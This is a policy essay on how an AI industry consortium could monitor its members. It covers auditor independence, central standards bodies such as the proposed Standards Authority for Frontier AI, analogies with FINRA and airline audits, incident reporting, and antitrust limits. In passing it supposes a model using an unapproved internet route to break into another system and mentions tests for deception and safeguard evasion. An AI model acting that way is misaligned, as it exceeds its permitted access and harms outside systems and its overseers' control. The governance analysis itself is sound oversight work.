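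The experiment can't establish how much each rule contributed, because the factories got all the rules together. The reduction in pollution also depended on the regulator, which could close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off. The regulator tended to reserve these penalties for extreme cases, which would explain why the dirtiest factories improved most. Honest reports might change much less at a company that nobody can punish.

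### What would carry over to AI

A version of the earlier deterrence condition, applied to auditors, shows why the package works. Suppose that a client's future business is worth V to an auditor, and that an honest bad report raises the chance of losing it by r. A back-check happens with probability b and exposes a lenient report with probability d, after which the auditor loses P. Honesty pays when

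b·d·P ≥ r·V.

Take an auditor that makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer. Discounted as in the earlier example about expulsion, that business is worth $2 million. If a bad report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $1 million. With back-checks on one audit in five and a 60% chance of exposing leniency, the penalty has to be at least $8.3 million, which could bankrupt a small firm. If a consortium assigns and pays the auditor, r might fall to 5 percentage points, and a penalty of $833,000 is enough. (These figures are invented.)

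Central payment would be the easiest of the Gujarat rules to copy. Brundage and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2026 AI auditing would make progress towards payment that doesn't come directly from the audited company. But an AI evaluator also gets access from the developer, which brings research results and a reputation that it can't get elsewhere. Even a non-profit that takes no fee could hesitate to write a report that might end its access. Members would therefore have to promise in advance to admit whichever assessor the consortium sends.

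Random assignment is difficult because the assessors aren't interchangeable. Apollo specialises in deception, SecureBio in biology and Goodfire in models' internal workings, so a random draw could assign biology specialists to check network settings. A consortium could instead draw at random from the two or three organisations able to do a particular job. It would also have to keep the chosen team in place for a while, since a new team needs weeks to learn a company's systems.

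Back-checks suit some AI findings much better than others. A second team can rerun a test if the developer has kept the same version of the model, or recheck the approvals for 50 test environments, but it can't check an overall judgement of risk in the same way. Gujarat's auditors compared their readings with a numerical limit, and a large discrepancy on a back-check was good evidence of a false report. Two AI evaluators who disagree about whether a model is dangerous may both be honest, so the consortium should probably penalise auditors only for factual errors, such as reporting a test that nobody ran.

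It would be especially useful to know whether AI auditors already slant their reports, as Gujarat's auditors did. Most of the evidence so far concerns terms of access, along with a few reports such as METR's in May. AI auditors seem to have less incentive to slant their reports in one respect, because METR and its peers care a great deal about safety and would lose their reputations if a false report came to light. Commercial auditors who begin competing for the Accord's contracts may have more ordinary business motives.

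### How many members could today's evaluators cover?

The staffing of the two programmes allows a rough estimate of how many evaluators a consortium would need. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI for four months. If every member had a permanent team like METR's, a consortium of 6 companies would need 36 evaluators, one of 20 would need 120, and one of 120 would need 720. If each company instead had one four-month visit a year, each team could serve three companies, and the totals would fall to 12, 40 and 240.

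Six organisations have roles in the programmes: METR, Apollo, Goodfire, Transluce, SecureBio and Accenture's Faculty. The table shows how many members two, six or twelve teams of six people could cover. Two teams have a published size. The other two figures are guesses that assume one or two teams from each organisation.

| Teams of six | Members with a permanent team | Members with a four-month visit each year | The same, with two organisations at each member |
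|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| 12 | 12 | 36 | 18 |

Today's evaluators could therefore probably cover a group of six. They could cover a group of twenty only with short visits and more teams than the companies have announced, and they could not come close to covering a group of 120. Even these estimates are optimistic, because evaluators also need time between visits to write reports and hire, and not every specialist can do a full audit.

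Six people may also be too few for one large developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He would still rather have the six than none. If an adequate team had 18 people, the figures in the table would be a third as large.

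Lighter reviews can cover more members. In February and March, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within a one-month window, with access to each company's most capable internal models. It published the report in May, about three months after the exercise began. Four such exercises a year, with different companies each time, would cover 16 members but leave METR fewer people for its embedded teams.

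Audit costs grow just as fast. By the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, one AAL-1 audit for each member would cost $1.8–3.6 million for a group of 6, $6–12 million for 20 and $36–72 million for 120. AAL-2 audits would cost at least about $6 million, $20 million and $120 million for the same groups. Even an AAL-1 audit at the low end of this range costs more than seven times the $40,000 assumed for a review in the earlier examples. Frontier developers can easily afford that, but it would be an unreasonable expense for a member that only uses a chatbot to summarise documents.

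A larger consortium makes it easier for auditors to stay independent. Brundage and colleagues mention a benchmark from other industries that treats an audit firm's independence as threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that serves only six frontier developers, and charges them equally, gets almost 17% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. The extra clients could be lower-tier members or companies outside the consortium.

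As with peer review, many checks on those lower-tier members don't require AI specialists. Ordinary security firms could do them, so the embedded teams could focus on the few members that train frontier models.

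## Handing the monitoring to a central body

In Gujarat, auditors became more honest once someone other than the factory chose and paid them. A consortium that wants a similar arrangement needs a body that acts for all its members. The consortium can give that body a little of the monitoring or nearly all of it, but members lose some control with each task they hand over.

| Task for the central body | What members give up | What they can still decide |
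|---|---|---|
| Write the standards | The final say on what counts as passing | Who checks them and who sees the result |
| Accredit auditors, or formally approve them as fit to assess members | The freedom to hire anyone | Which approved auditor to hire |
| Assign an auditor to each member | The chance to pick a lenient one | How much the auditor sees, unless the rules settle that too |
| Inspect members with its own staff | The right to turn an inspector away | How to respond to the findings |
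| Keep a common record of results | Control over who learns of a bad result | What to publish beyond the record |

A consortium should write the standards first, but it can take the other steps in any order. Without standards, two auditors might approve quite different practices, which would make a record of their verdicts misleading.

Inspections by the body's own staff create a security risk that its other tasks mostly don't. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that a body with access to every frontier developer's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Even a developer with excellent security would then depend on the security of an organisation it doesn't control.

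### Hassabis's proposal of July 2026

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a central body on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokers under government supervision. The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* describes how it would work:

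1. The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that met them would count as "Frontier-class", whether its weights were open or closed and whatever country it came from.
2. The developer would share the model up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
3. The body would test it for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, for deception and for attempts to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help where national security was involved.
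4. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the US.

Hassabis wanted the board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

The 30-day limit makes it possible to estimate the workload. If six developers each release four models a year, and every review takes the full 30 days, the body would have about two models under review on an average day. With twenty frontier developers, it would have between six and seven. Releases tend to bunch together, though, so either the body would need spare testers for busy months or developers would have to wait.

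Hassabis had talked to nearly every major developer before he published his plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Altman called the plan "thoughtful", and Musk thought it was a good starting point for discussion. Fortune (2026) also listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the plan's supporters.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from the agency's first day. He based the idea on the US Federal Aviation Administration. The two plans differ most at the start, when Hassabis's body could test a model but not stop its release.

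### How the government dropped out

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of 2026. Within days, the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, but its draft executive order then stalled. The two reported explanations could both be true. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the order lacked support inside the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia.

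The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus first. The three companies were already talking before Amodei's public call for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working together. On 24 September, The Information reported a tentative name for the body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a plan to start it without government oversight.

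| | Hassabis's proposal, July | The Authority as reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Federal oversight | None at the start |
| Testing before release | By the body, with federal help | By outside organisations with the Authority's support; its own role undecided |
| First to be covered | Every developer of a frontier-class model | Probably not Meta or many developers of open models |
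| Membership | Developers whose models meet the benchmarks | Undecided |
| Force | Voluntary, later a condition of release in the US | No enforcement powers announced |

The Authority's main jobs would be to support outside organisations that test models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, define what developers' existing voluntary commitments mean in practice, and set qualifications for auditors. Defining the commitments could be the most useful of these. For example, the Authority could turn the White House Accord's promise about unintended access into something like the six items proposed earlier.

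The argument over direct testing is partly about resources. The US government already tests some models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but some members of the companies' working group think it has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly. 李 reports that these members want the Authority to run tests too, but that nobody has settled how the two would divide the work. If both ran the same tests, each could at least check the other's results.

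The working group had considered some well-known people to lead the Authority, though it had not approached all of them. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject, but the Authority would set qualifications for METR and standards for OpenAI. Because so few experts are available, requiring advisers to recuse themselves from decisions about their own organizations is probably more realistic than excluding them.

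In December 2026 the Authority still appears to be a plan. A news aggregator reported a formal launch in early October, but neither the companies nor any established news outlet seems to have confirmed it. At the end of November, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Amodei was asking for laws that would require outside evaluators and let the government halt development. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman were still calling for common safety standards, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. These appeals don't rule out the possibility that the Authority has quietly started work.

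If the Authority started work in early 2027, it would open just after the White House Accord's deadline for hiring external auditors. It might then have to tell one of its founders that the founder's newly hired auditor was unqualified.

### Objections from competitors and critics

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Cohere has since signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised to develop common technical standards,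 so Gomez evidently accepts some cooperation with his larger rivals.

Developers of open models have a similar complaint. If the Authority leaves them out of its first evaluations, they avoid some expense but may have no say in standards that apply to them later. For instance, a test that assumes the developer can monitor every use of its model would fail any model that people can download and run themselves. Open-source developers would have had seats on Hassabis's original board, where they could have objected to such a rule, and restoring those seats would be an easy improvement.

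The Authority could test an open model without its developer's consent, because anyone can download it. But by then it would be too late to prevent the release. A closed model is harder to test without permission, though it can be withdrawn more easily after release.

Other critics doubt that self-regulation will restrain anyone. Stan reports that Bill Gates called it insufficient for AI. According to 李's summary of reporting by The Information, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and politicians sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the July proposal had "no plan" for models that turn out to be dangerous (quoted by thezvi in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*).

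Soares's objection is a little unfair to Hassabis, whose plan would eventually have kept a failing model off the US market. It applies better to the September version, which lacked that legal power. A developer could receive a terrible result and release the model anyway, unless the members had agreed in advance not to.

Foreign developers would have even less reason to cooperate. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that the only incentive Hassabis offered them was access to the American market, and a private authority couldn't offer that.

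### What makes FINRA work

FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, examines the firms and punishes violations. Its members pay for it, mostly through fees, and its revenue is over $1 billion a year, several hundred times the Frontier Model Forum's. Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong, so members can hardly refuse to pay.

FINRA examines each member firm every one to four years, depending on how likely it estimates the firm is to cause harm and how much harm that would be. Complaints and suspicious trading can lead to an extra examination at any time. An AI consortium could easily do the same, with incident reports and new models prompting the extra examinations.

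The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA by approving its rules, inspecting its work and hearing appeals from firms it has punished. Congress's audit office, GAO, reports every three years on how well the SEC supervises FINRA. FINRA's board must also have more public members than industry members. Under the September design, industry would fund the Authority, as it funds FINRA, but the Authority would have no compulsory membership or supervisor.

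Even the full arrangement can fail badly. Allen Stanford ran a fraud of about $7 billion in which a FINRA member brokerage sold certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Examiners had doubted whether the certificates were securities, so they were unsure of their authority to pursue the matter.

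The SEC's inspector general found that staff in its Fort Worth office had suspected Stanford of fraud since 1997, but the SEC did not sue until 2009. A second organisation therefore adds less protection than it seems to if each can treat a difficult case as someone else's responsibility.

An AI authority could make the same mistake with a model that a bank connects to its payment system. The authority might regard the model as a banking matter, and the bank's regulator might regard it as an AI matter. The simplest rule is that whoever receives a warning has to pursue it until another named body accepts responsibility for it in writing.

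### How airlines share one audit

Airlines sell seats on each other's flights, so each wants to know that its partners are safe. Before 2003, they often audited one another separately. That year, their trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), introduced the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA).

For most of the programme's history, an audit has worked like this:

1. IATA writes the standards, more than 900 of them, and accredits a small number of audit firms.
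2. The airline hires one of these firms, which examines its management, flying, maintenance, cabin, cargo and security.
3. The airline corrects every failure to meet a mandatory standard.
4. IATA adds the airline to a public register, normally for two years.
5. Other airlines can ask for the full report, and the audited airline decides whether to let them see it.

IATA later made registration a condition of membership. The register also includes airlines that don't belong to IATA, so an airline can accept the checks without joining. More recently, IATA moved to a risk-based audit that focuses on the areas that matter most at each airline.

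Airlines that share audit reports don't have to audit every partner separately. AI companies could save as much work, provided they trust the audit criteria. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, an initiative that would write specifications for outside checkers so that different organisations could reuse the same evidence.

It is harder to show that the audits prevent accidents. By IATA's figures for 2024, airlines on the register had about 0.9 accidents per million flights, compared with about 1.7 for other airlines. But airlines that pass may already have newer aircraft, more money and stricter national regulators.

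This selection could explain the whole gap, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the audit has no effect, and airlines from strictly regulated countries have 0.7 accidents per million flights while airlines from elsewhere have 1.9. If airlines from strict countries operate five sixths of the registered airlines' flights, the average rate for registered airlines is 0.9. If they operate only one sixth of the unregistered airlines' flights, the average for unregistered airlines is 1.7, which gives exactly the reported gap.

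The real audit surely does some good, since airlines have to repair the faults it finds. A better test would compare each airline's record before and after its first audit with the record of similar airlines that had not yet joined. Serious accidents are so rare that the study would need many years of data or would have to include smaller incidents. An AI consortium could start recording both serious accidents and smaller incidents before its first audits, so that it would not have to guess later whether the audits helped.

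### When a mixed board decides

The Global Network Initiative deals with a subject closer to AI. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Its member companies promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand personal data or the removal of content.

The Initiative accredits outside assessors. Every few years, a company chooses one and pays for an assessment. The assessor reviews the company's procedures and how it handled a sample of real government demands, then reports to the Initiative's board. Companies hold half the board's ordinary seats and the other groups hold the rest. The board decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to keep its promises and is improving over time.

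This division of work would suit an AI consortium. An assessor can determine whether a company followed its own procedure in ten cases, but deciding whether its efforts are good enough is partly a matter of values. People outside the industry should have a say in that decision.

Outsiders can't learn much from the Initiative's verdicts. In the 2018–19 round, the board found that all eleven companies it considered were making good-faith efforts. They may have been, but a standard that broad would also be hard to fail. The public reads only a summary of the evidence, so it can't easily tell which explanation is right.

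Assessors also can't see everything. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left the Initiative. It had lost confidence in the assessments because the law prevented companies from disclosing some of the government's secret demands. An AI authority will have the same problem with classified test results. Nguyen and colleagues suggest agreeing on levels of disclosure from the start, with public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and a classified category for the most dangerous details.

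### Central bodies inside a larger one

One body may be unable to understand 120 very different members. An alternative is to organise monitoring and other work in several layers. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found this arrangement among farmers, fishers and villagers who managed shared resources. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed it as the last of eight features of long-lasting groups, one that applies to resources that are part of a larger system. Some Filipino irrigation associations, for instance, ran their own canals and belonged to a federation that maintained the dam they shared.

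The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) uses such layers to monitor laws against money laundering in more than 200 countries and territories. It has about 40 members, and nine regional bodies cover most of the rest of the world. The FATF and the regional bodies use the same standards and method, and assessors from other countries write each country's report.

Two checks keep a regional body from quietly giving its own members easier grades. Reviewers from outside the assessment team read a draft report and look for ratings that don't match the evidence. After the regional body adopts the report, other members of the worldwide network can still object to a serious inconsistency, and the body may have to correct the report before publication.

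Layers of monitoring do not guarantee that countries catch criminals. In 2022, the FATF reported that 76% of assessed countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but it rated the practical results much lower. Assessors can check a law against a standard by reading it, but its effects are much harder to measure.

An AI consortium of 120 members could divide them into six groups of twenty by what they do, such as frontier developers, banks and security firms. Each group would have its own body to review its twenty members every year. If a central body repeated two reviews from each group, it would do 12 a year, the whole budget in the earlier examples. The six groups would still have to pay for 120 reviews between them, but the money would go to inspectors who understand the kind of member they review, such as banks.

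Suppose that one group's body misses a serious problem in 30% of its reviews, and that the central team always finds the problem when it repeats a review. If the central team repeats two of the group's reviews each year, it has a 51% chance of exposing the weakness within one year and an 88% chance within three. That is slow for a group of frontier developers, so the central body should probably repeat more reviews there and fewer among companies that only use chatbots.

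### Who checks the monitor

Unlike the banker in Diamond's model, a central body for AI faces no automatic penalty for monitoring badly, so members need other ways to notice poor work.

They can start with the board. If six founding companies each have a seat, a public majority requires seven outsiders, and a board of 13 can still hold a useful discussion. With twenty members, the board would need 41 people, so larger groups have to elect a few representatives. FINRA reserves some of its industry seats for small firms so that the biggest can't fill them all, which might address part of Gomez's complaint.

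A board's public majority may not stay independent. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and the board slowly moves away from public priorities as a result. A former official might join the board with no ties to industry and later accept work from a member's investor. The consortium could ask for a new declaration of interests every year and let an outside institution appoint the public members.

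The body's funding could also limit its independence. If six companies pay equal shares, the body would need a reserve worth a third of its annual budget to replace one company's dues for two years. With twenty equal payers, it would need a tenth. In a group of 120, the frontier developers would probably still pay most of the dues, so the number of members alone is a poor measure of the body's independence.

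Nguyen and colleagues would go further and separate funding by task. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools but not for writing the standards, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Each company would also commit to several years of both funding and access in a single agreement, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad report. Finding neutral funding for the standards could take time, but writing standards is much cheaper than testing models, so governments or foundations might well cover the cost.

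The body also needs to repeat some of the audits done by the firms it accredits. The last column shows how long it takes to repeat six audits from each firm if the body repeats one audit in five, six firms share the work equally, and each member is audited once a year. Six repeats give an 88% chance of exposing a firm that misses a serious problem in 30% of its audits.

| Members | Repeats a year | Repeats per firm a year | Years needed |
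|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 30 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.67 | 9 |
| 120 | 24 | 4 | 1.5 |

A large consortium can therefore judge its auditors much sooner, as long as the number of audit firms doesn't grow with the membership. A consortium of six members would do better to use two audit firms and repeat every audit. After two years it would have six repeats for each firm, but it would pay for twice as many audits.

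A body outside the consortium could also oversee the auditors. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits. The agency would publish a list of enrolled auditors and let people report misconduct. Such a list is weaker than accreditation because enrolling doesn't show that an auditor is competent. But it would help a consortium in another state find out about past complaints against an auditor, even if the auditor had since moved to new clients.

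Another California bill, SB 813, would have given the state more power. Under its first version, from 2025, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers and could have withdrawn that approval. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage, which is a much stronger reason to accept checks than a badge on a website. The defence would also have made a lenient certifier more dangerous, because victims could have found it harder to win compensation from a carelessly certified developer. If several approved bodies had competed for developers' fees, the attorney general would have had to notice which of them never refused anyone.

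## Reporting findings and dealing with members that fall short

Suppose a checker samples 50 of a developer's test environments and finds one with an open route to the internet that nobody approved. This is a breach under the six items proposed earlier for the White House Accord. It has done no harm yet, and an engineer could close the route in an afternoon. The consortium has to work out whom to tell, what it can legally do, and how hard to press the developer if the route stays open.

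### Who hears about a breach

The checker should report a finding to the developer first, because the developer can fix the problem and may be able to show that the checker misread the settings. Others need less detail, and most can be told later.

| Who | What they need to know | When | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | The whole finding and the evidence | As soon as the checker has copied the records | It alters the records |
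| The other members | The kind of weakness, usually without the company's name | Within days, in case they have the same one | A rival guesses the name and tells customers |
| A regulator | The name and the facts, if the law requires a report or people are in danger | By the legal deadline | Members tell the checker less next time |
| The public | The name, the broken commitment and whether the company has repaired the problem | After the member has replied, if the breach is serious or the repair is late | Attackers use the technical details |

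If a model has already used the route to enter someone else's system, the owner of that system can't wait for any of this.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a three-tiered approach to sharing the results of safety tests for biological risks, which weighs the benefits of openness against the danger of revealing harmful information. The same reasoning works for breaches, since a consortium can tell the public that a company skipped a test for weapons knowledge without revealing the test's questions.

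### What the Forum's members tell each other

All the Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share certain information about frontier AI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt training data;
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
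- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

Members share information voluntarily and only with each other. They can use what they receive only for nine safety purposes, such as improving threat detection, testing and safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

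In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. But the update doesn't give the number of warnings or say how many came from each company, so readers can't tell whether all six members shared information or one shared it and the other five only received it.

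Nothing in the update shows that a member broke a commitment. A jailbreak is a weakness in a model, and a company's model can have one even if the company has kept all its commitments. There would be evidence of a breach if, for example, the company had committed to fixing known jailbreaks within 30 days and records showed that it took 90.

The nine permitted uses don't include judging another member either, so a company that learned from a shared warning that a rival had skipped a test probably couldn't base a complaint on that warning. The agreement may well help members make their models safer, but a consortium that wants to enforce commitments would need a second channel with different rules.

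### Why candour and publicity conflict

Companies share fewer safety concerns when they expect doing so to hurt them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that sharing a concern with other companies not by itself trigger a duty to report it to the authorities. It recommends formal reports for clearly defined incidents and voluntary sharing for near misses and other early signs. AI companies would obviously benefit from this advice, but nuclear operators also keep their reviews confidential to encourage candour. Outsiders then can't tell whether anyone has acted on the findings.

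A rough calculation shows the company's choice. Suppose that it discovers a break-in by its own model that nobody else has noticed. Reporting the break-in costs R in lost business and penalties. Hiding it costs H if the truth comes out, which happens with probability u. Reporting pays when

R ≤ u·H.

If a hidden incident has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it has to be five times as bad for the company as reporting it, or the company has no reason to report. Publishing every incident under the company's name makes reporting worse for the company, so silence becomes more attractive unless the consortium also raises the chance of discovery or the penalty for concealment. It can raise the chance of discovery by comparing incident logs with system records, and raise the penalty by treating concealment as a much worse breach than the incident itself.

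American aviation mainly lowers R. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that reports don't go to the regulator. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally escapes a fine or a suspended licence, but crimes and accidents aren't covered.

The 72-hour rule proposed earlier for the White House Accord would lower R in a similar way, because it penalises companies for reporting a break-in late, not for the break-in itself. A checker who found the same problem independently could still use that evidence. The public register would list late reports and overdue repairs instead of ranking companies by how many incidents they had admitted.

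Warnings get harder to keep confidential as the group grows. To take invented figures, if three people at each member read a warning and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 2% with 6 members, 6% with 20 and 30% with 120. A leak is also harder to trace among 360 readers than among 18. The readers' interests vary more too. A warning to everyone in the Open Secure AI Alliance would reach BlackRock, a huge investor, along with banks and retailers that might be customers of the company the warning is about.

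A large consortium could send most members a short description of the weakness and give details only to those that run similar systems. If those are the six frontier developers, only 18 people would see the details, however large the consortium is. Removing the company's name protects it better in a large group than in a small one, because in a group of six the other five can often guess which company it is. The Forum will soon have to deal with some of these issues, because it plans to try sharing with frontier companies that aren't members.

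### What competition law allows

US antitrust law affects what a consortium can do with a finding. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. But a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, so courts don't consider the companies' reasons for making them.

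Exchanging technical warnings is the activity that carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement covered technical information, such as signs of an attack, and not prices, output or business plans. If a member reports that "our model failed its biology test, so the launch moves from March to June", the consortium should pass on the test failure but leave out the launch dates, which are commercial secrets.

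A central monitor also has to keep each member's confidential information from the others. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that liability in two recent American cases about pricing software depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. European enforcers can pursue such cases without proving a formal agreement, because an exchange of information can be enough. A monitor that used one member's release plans to advise another would be taking an antitrust risk, even though safety monitoring is very different from setting prices.

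Agreeing to delay releases is much riskier. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. He compares three versions:

1. Each company decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
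2. The companies sign an agreement to pause. A court could treat it as an illegal limit on output without hearing the safety argument.
3. Each company makes a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.

A pause needs definite promises, verification and penalties to work, but these are also good evidence of an agreement between competitors.

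Safety may be a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to recommend years of litigation without knowing whether a court would agree.

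Excluding a rival can also break the law. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the American Gas Association had denied its seal of approval to a safe burner, based on tests influenced by competitors, and that gas companies wouldn't supply customers who used the burner. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. The court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), where a buying group of about 100 shops had expelled a member without a hearing. It held that expulsion was automatically illegal only if the group had market power or controlled something that members needed to compete.

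Expulsion from a consortium deters members best when they can hardly do business without membership, but that is also when it creates the most legal risk. Written criteria, a hearing and an appeal to someone who doesn't work for a competitor would help the consortium show that it was punishing a breach rather than excluding a rival.

### Whether AI companies need a waiver

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging". He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

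Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed, saying that the company's safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need a waiver. He compared this work to airlines helping each other with safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was hostile to the idea on the same day. Speaking for himself, he said he would be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an exemption, because together these could protect them from new competitors. He said this sounded like "moat digging." His opinion fits what he said in August, when he called competition between developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). In his view, an exemption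 would put healthy competition at risk.

Several other officials and critics see no need for an exemption either. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and discusses how to organise safety talks in the meantime.

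The disagreement is partly about what the companies want to do. Lehane is probably right if they want to exchange warnings and develop tests. Amodei has a stronger case if they want to agree on how fast to improve their models, since that looks much more like a limit on output. The companies' requests may also have become broader. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked contributors whether such a slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

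Companies that make safety agreements can face private lawsuits whatever regulators think. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance, and they cite the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They want three times their losses. They may well lose, but a company that reads the complaint will hesitate to ask publicly whether a safety agreement is legal.

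A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. That would cover most warnings but, as NDTV Profit describes the bill, not agreed delays or expulsions. In September, Congress looked unlikely to pass any of the AI proposals before the end of the year.

In the meantime, a consortium could send its rules to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. In 2000 the department gave one to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted to help energy companies share information about cyberattacks. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. A favourable letter wouldn't stop consumers or state attorneys general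 from suing, although a judge might find it persuasive.

### A ladder of sanctions

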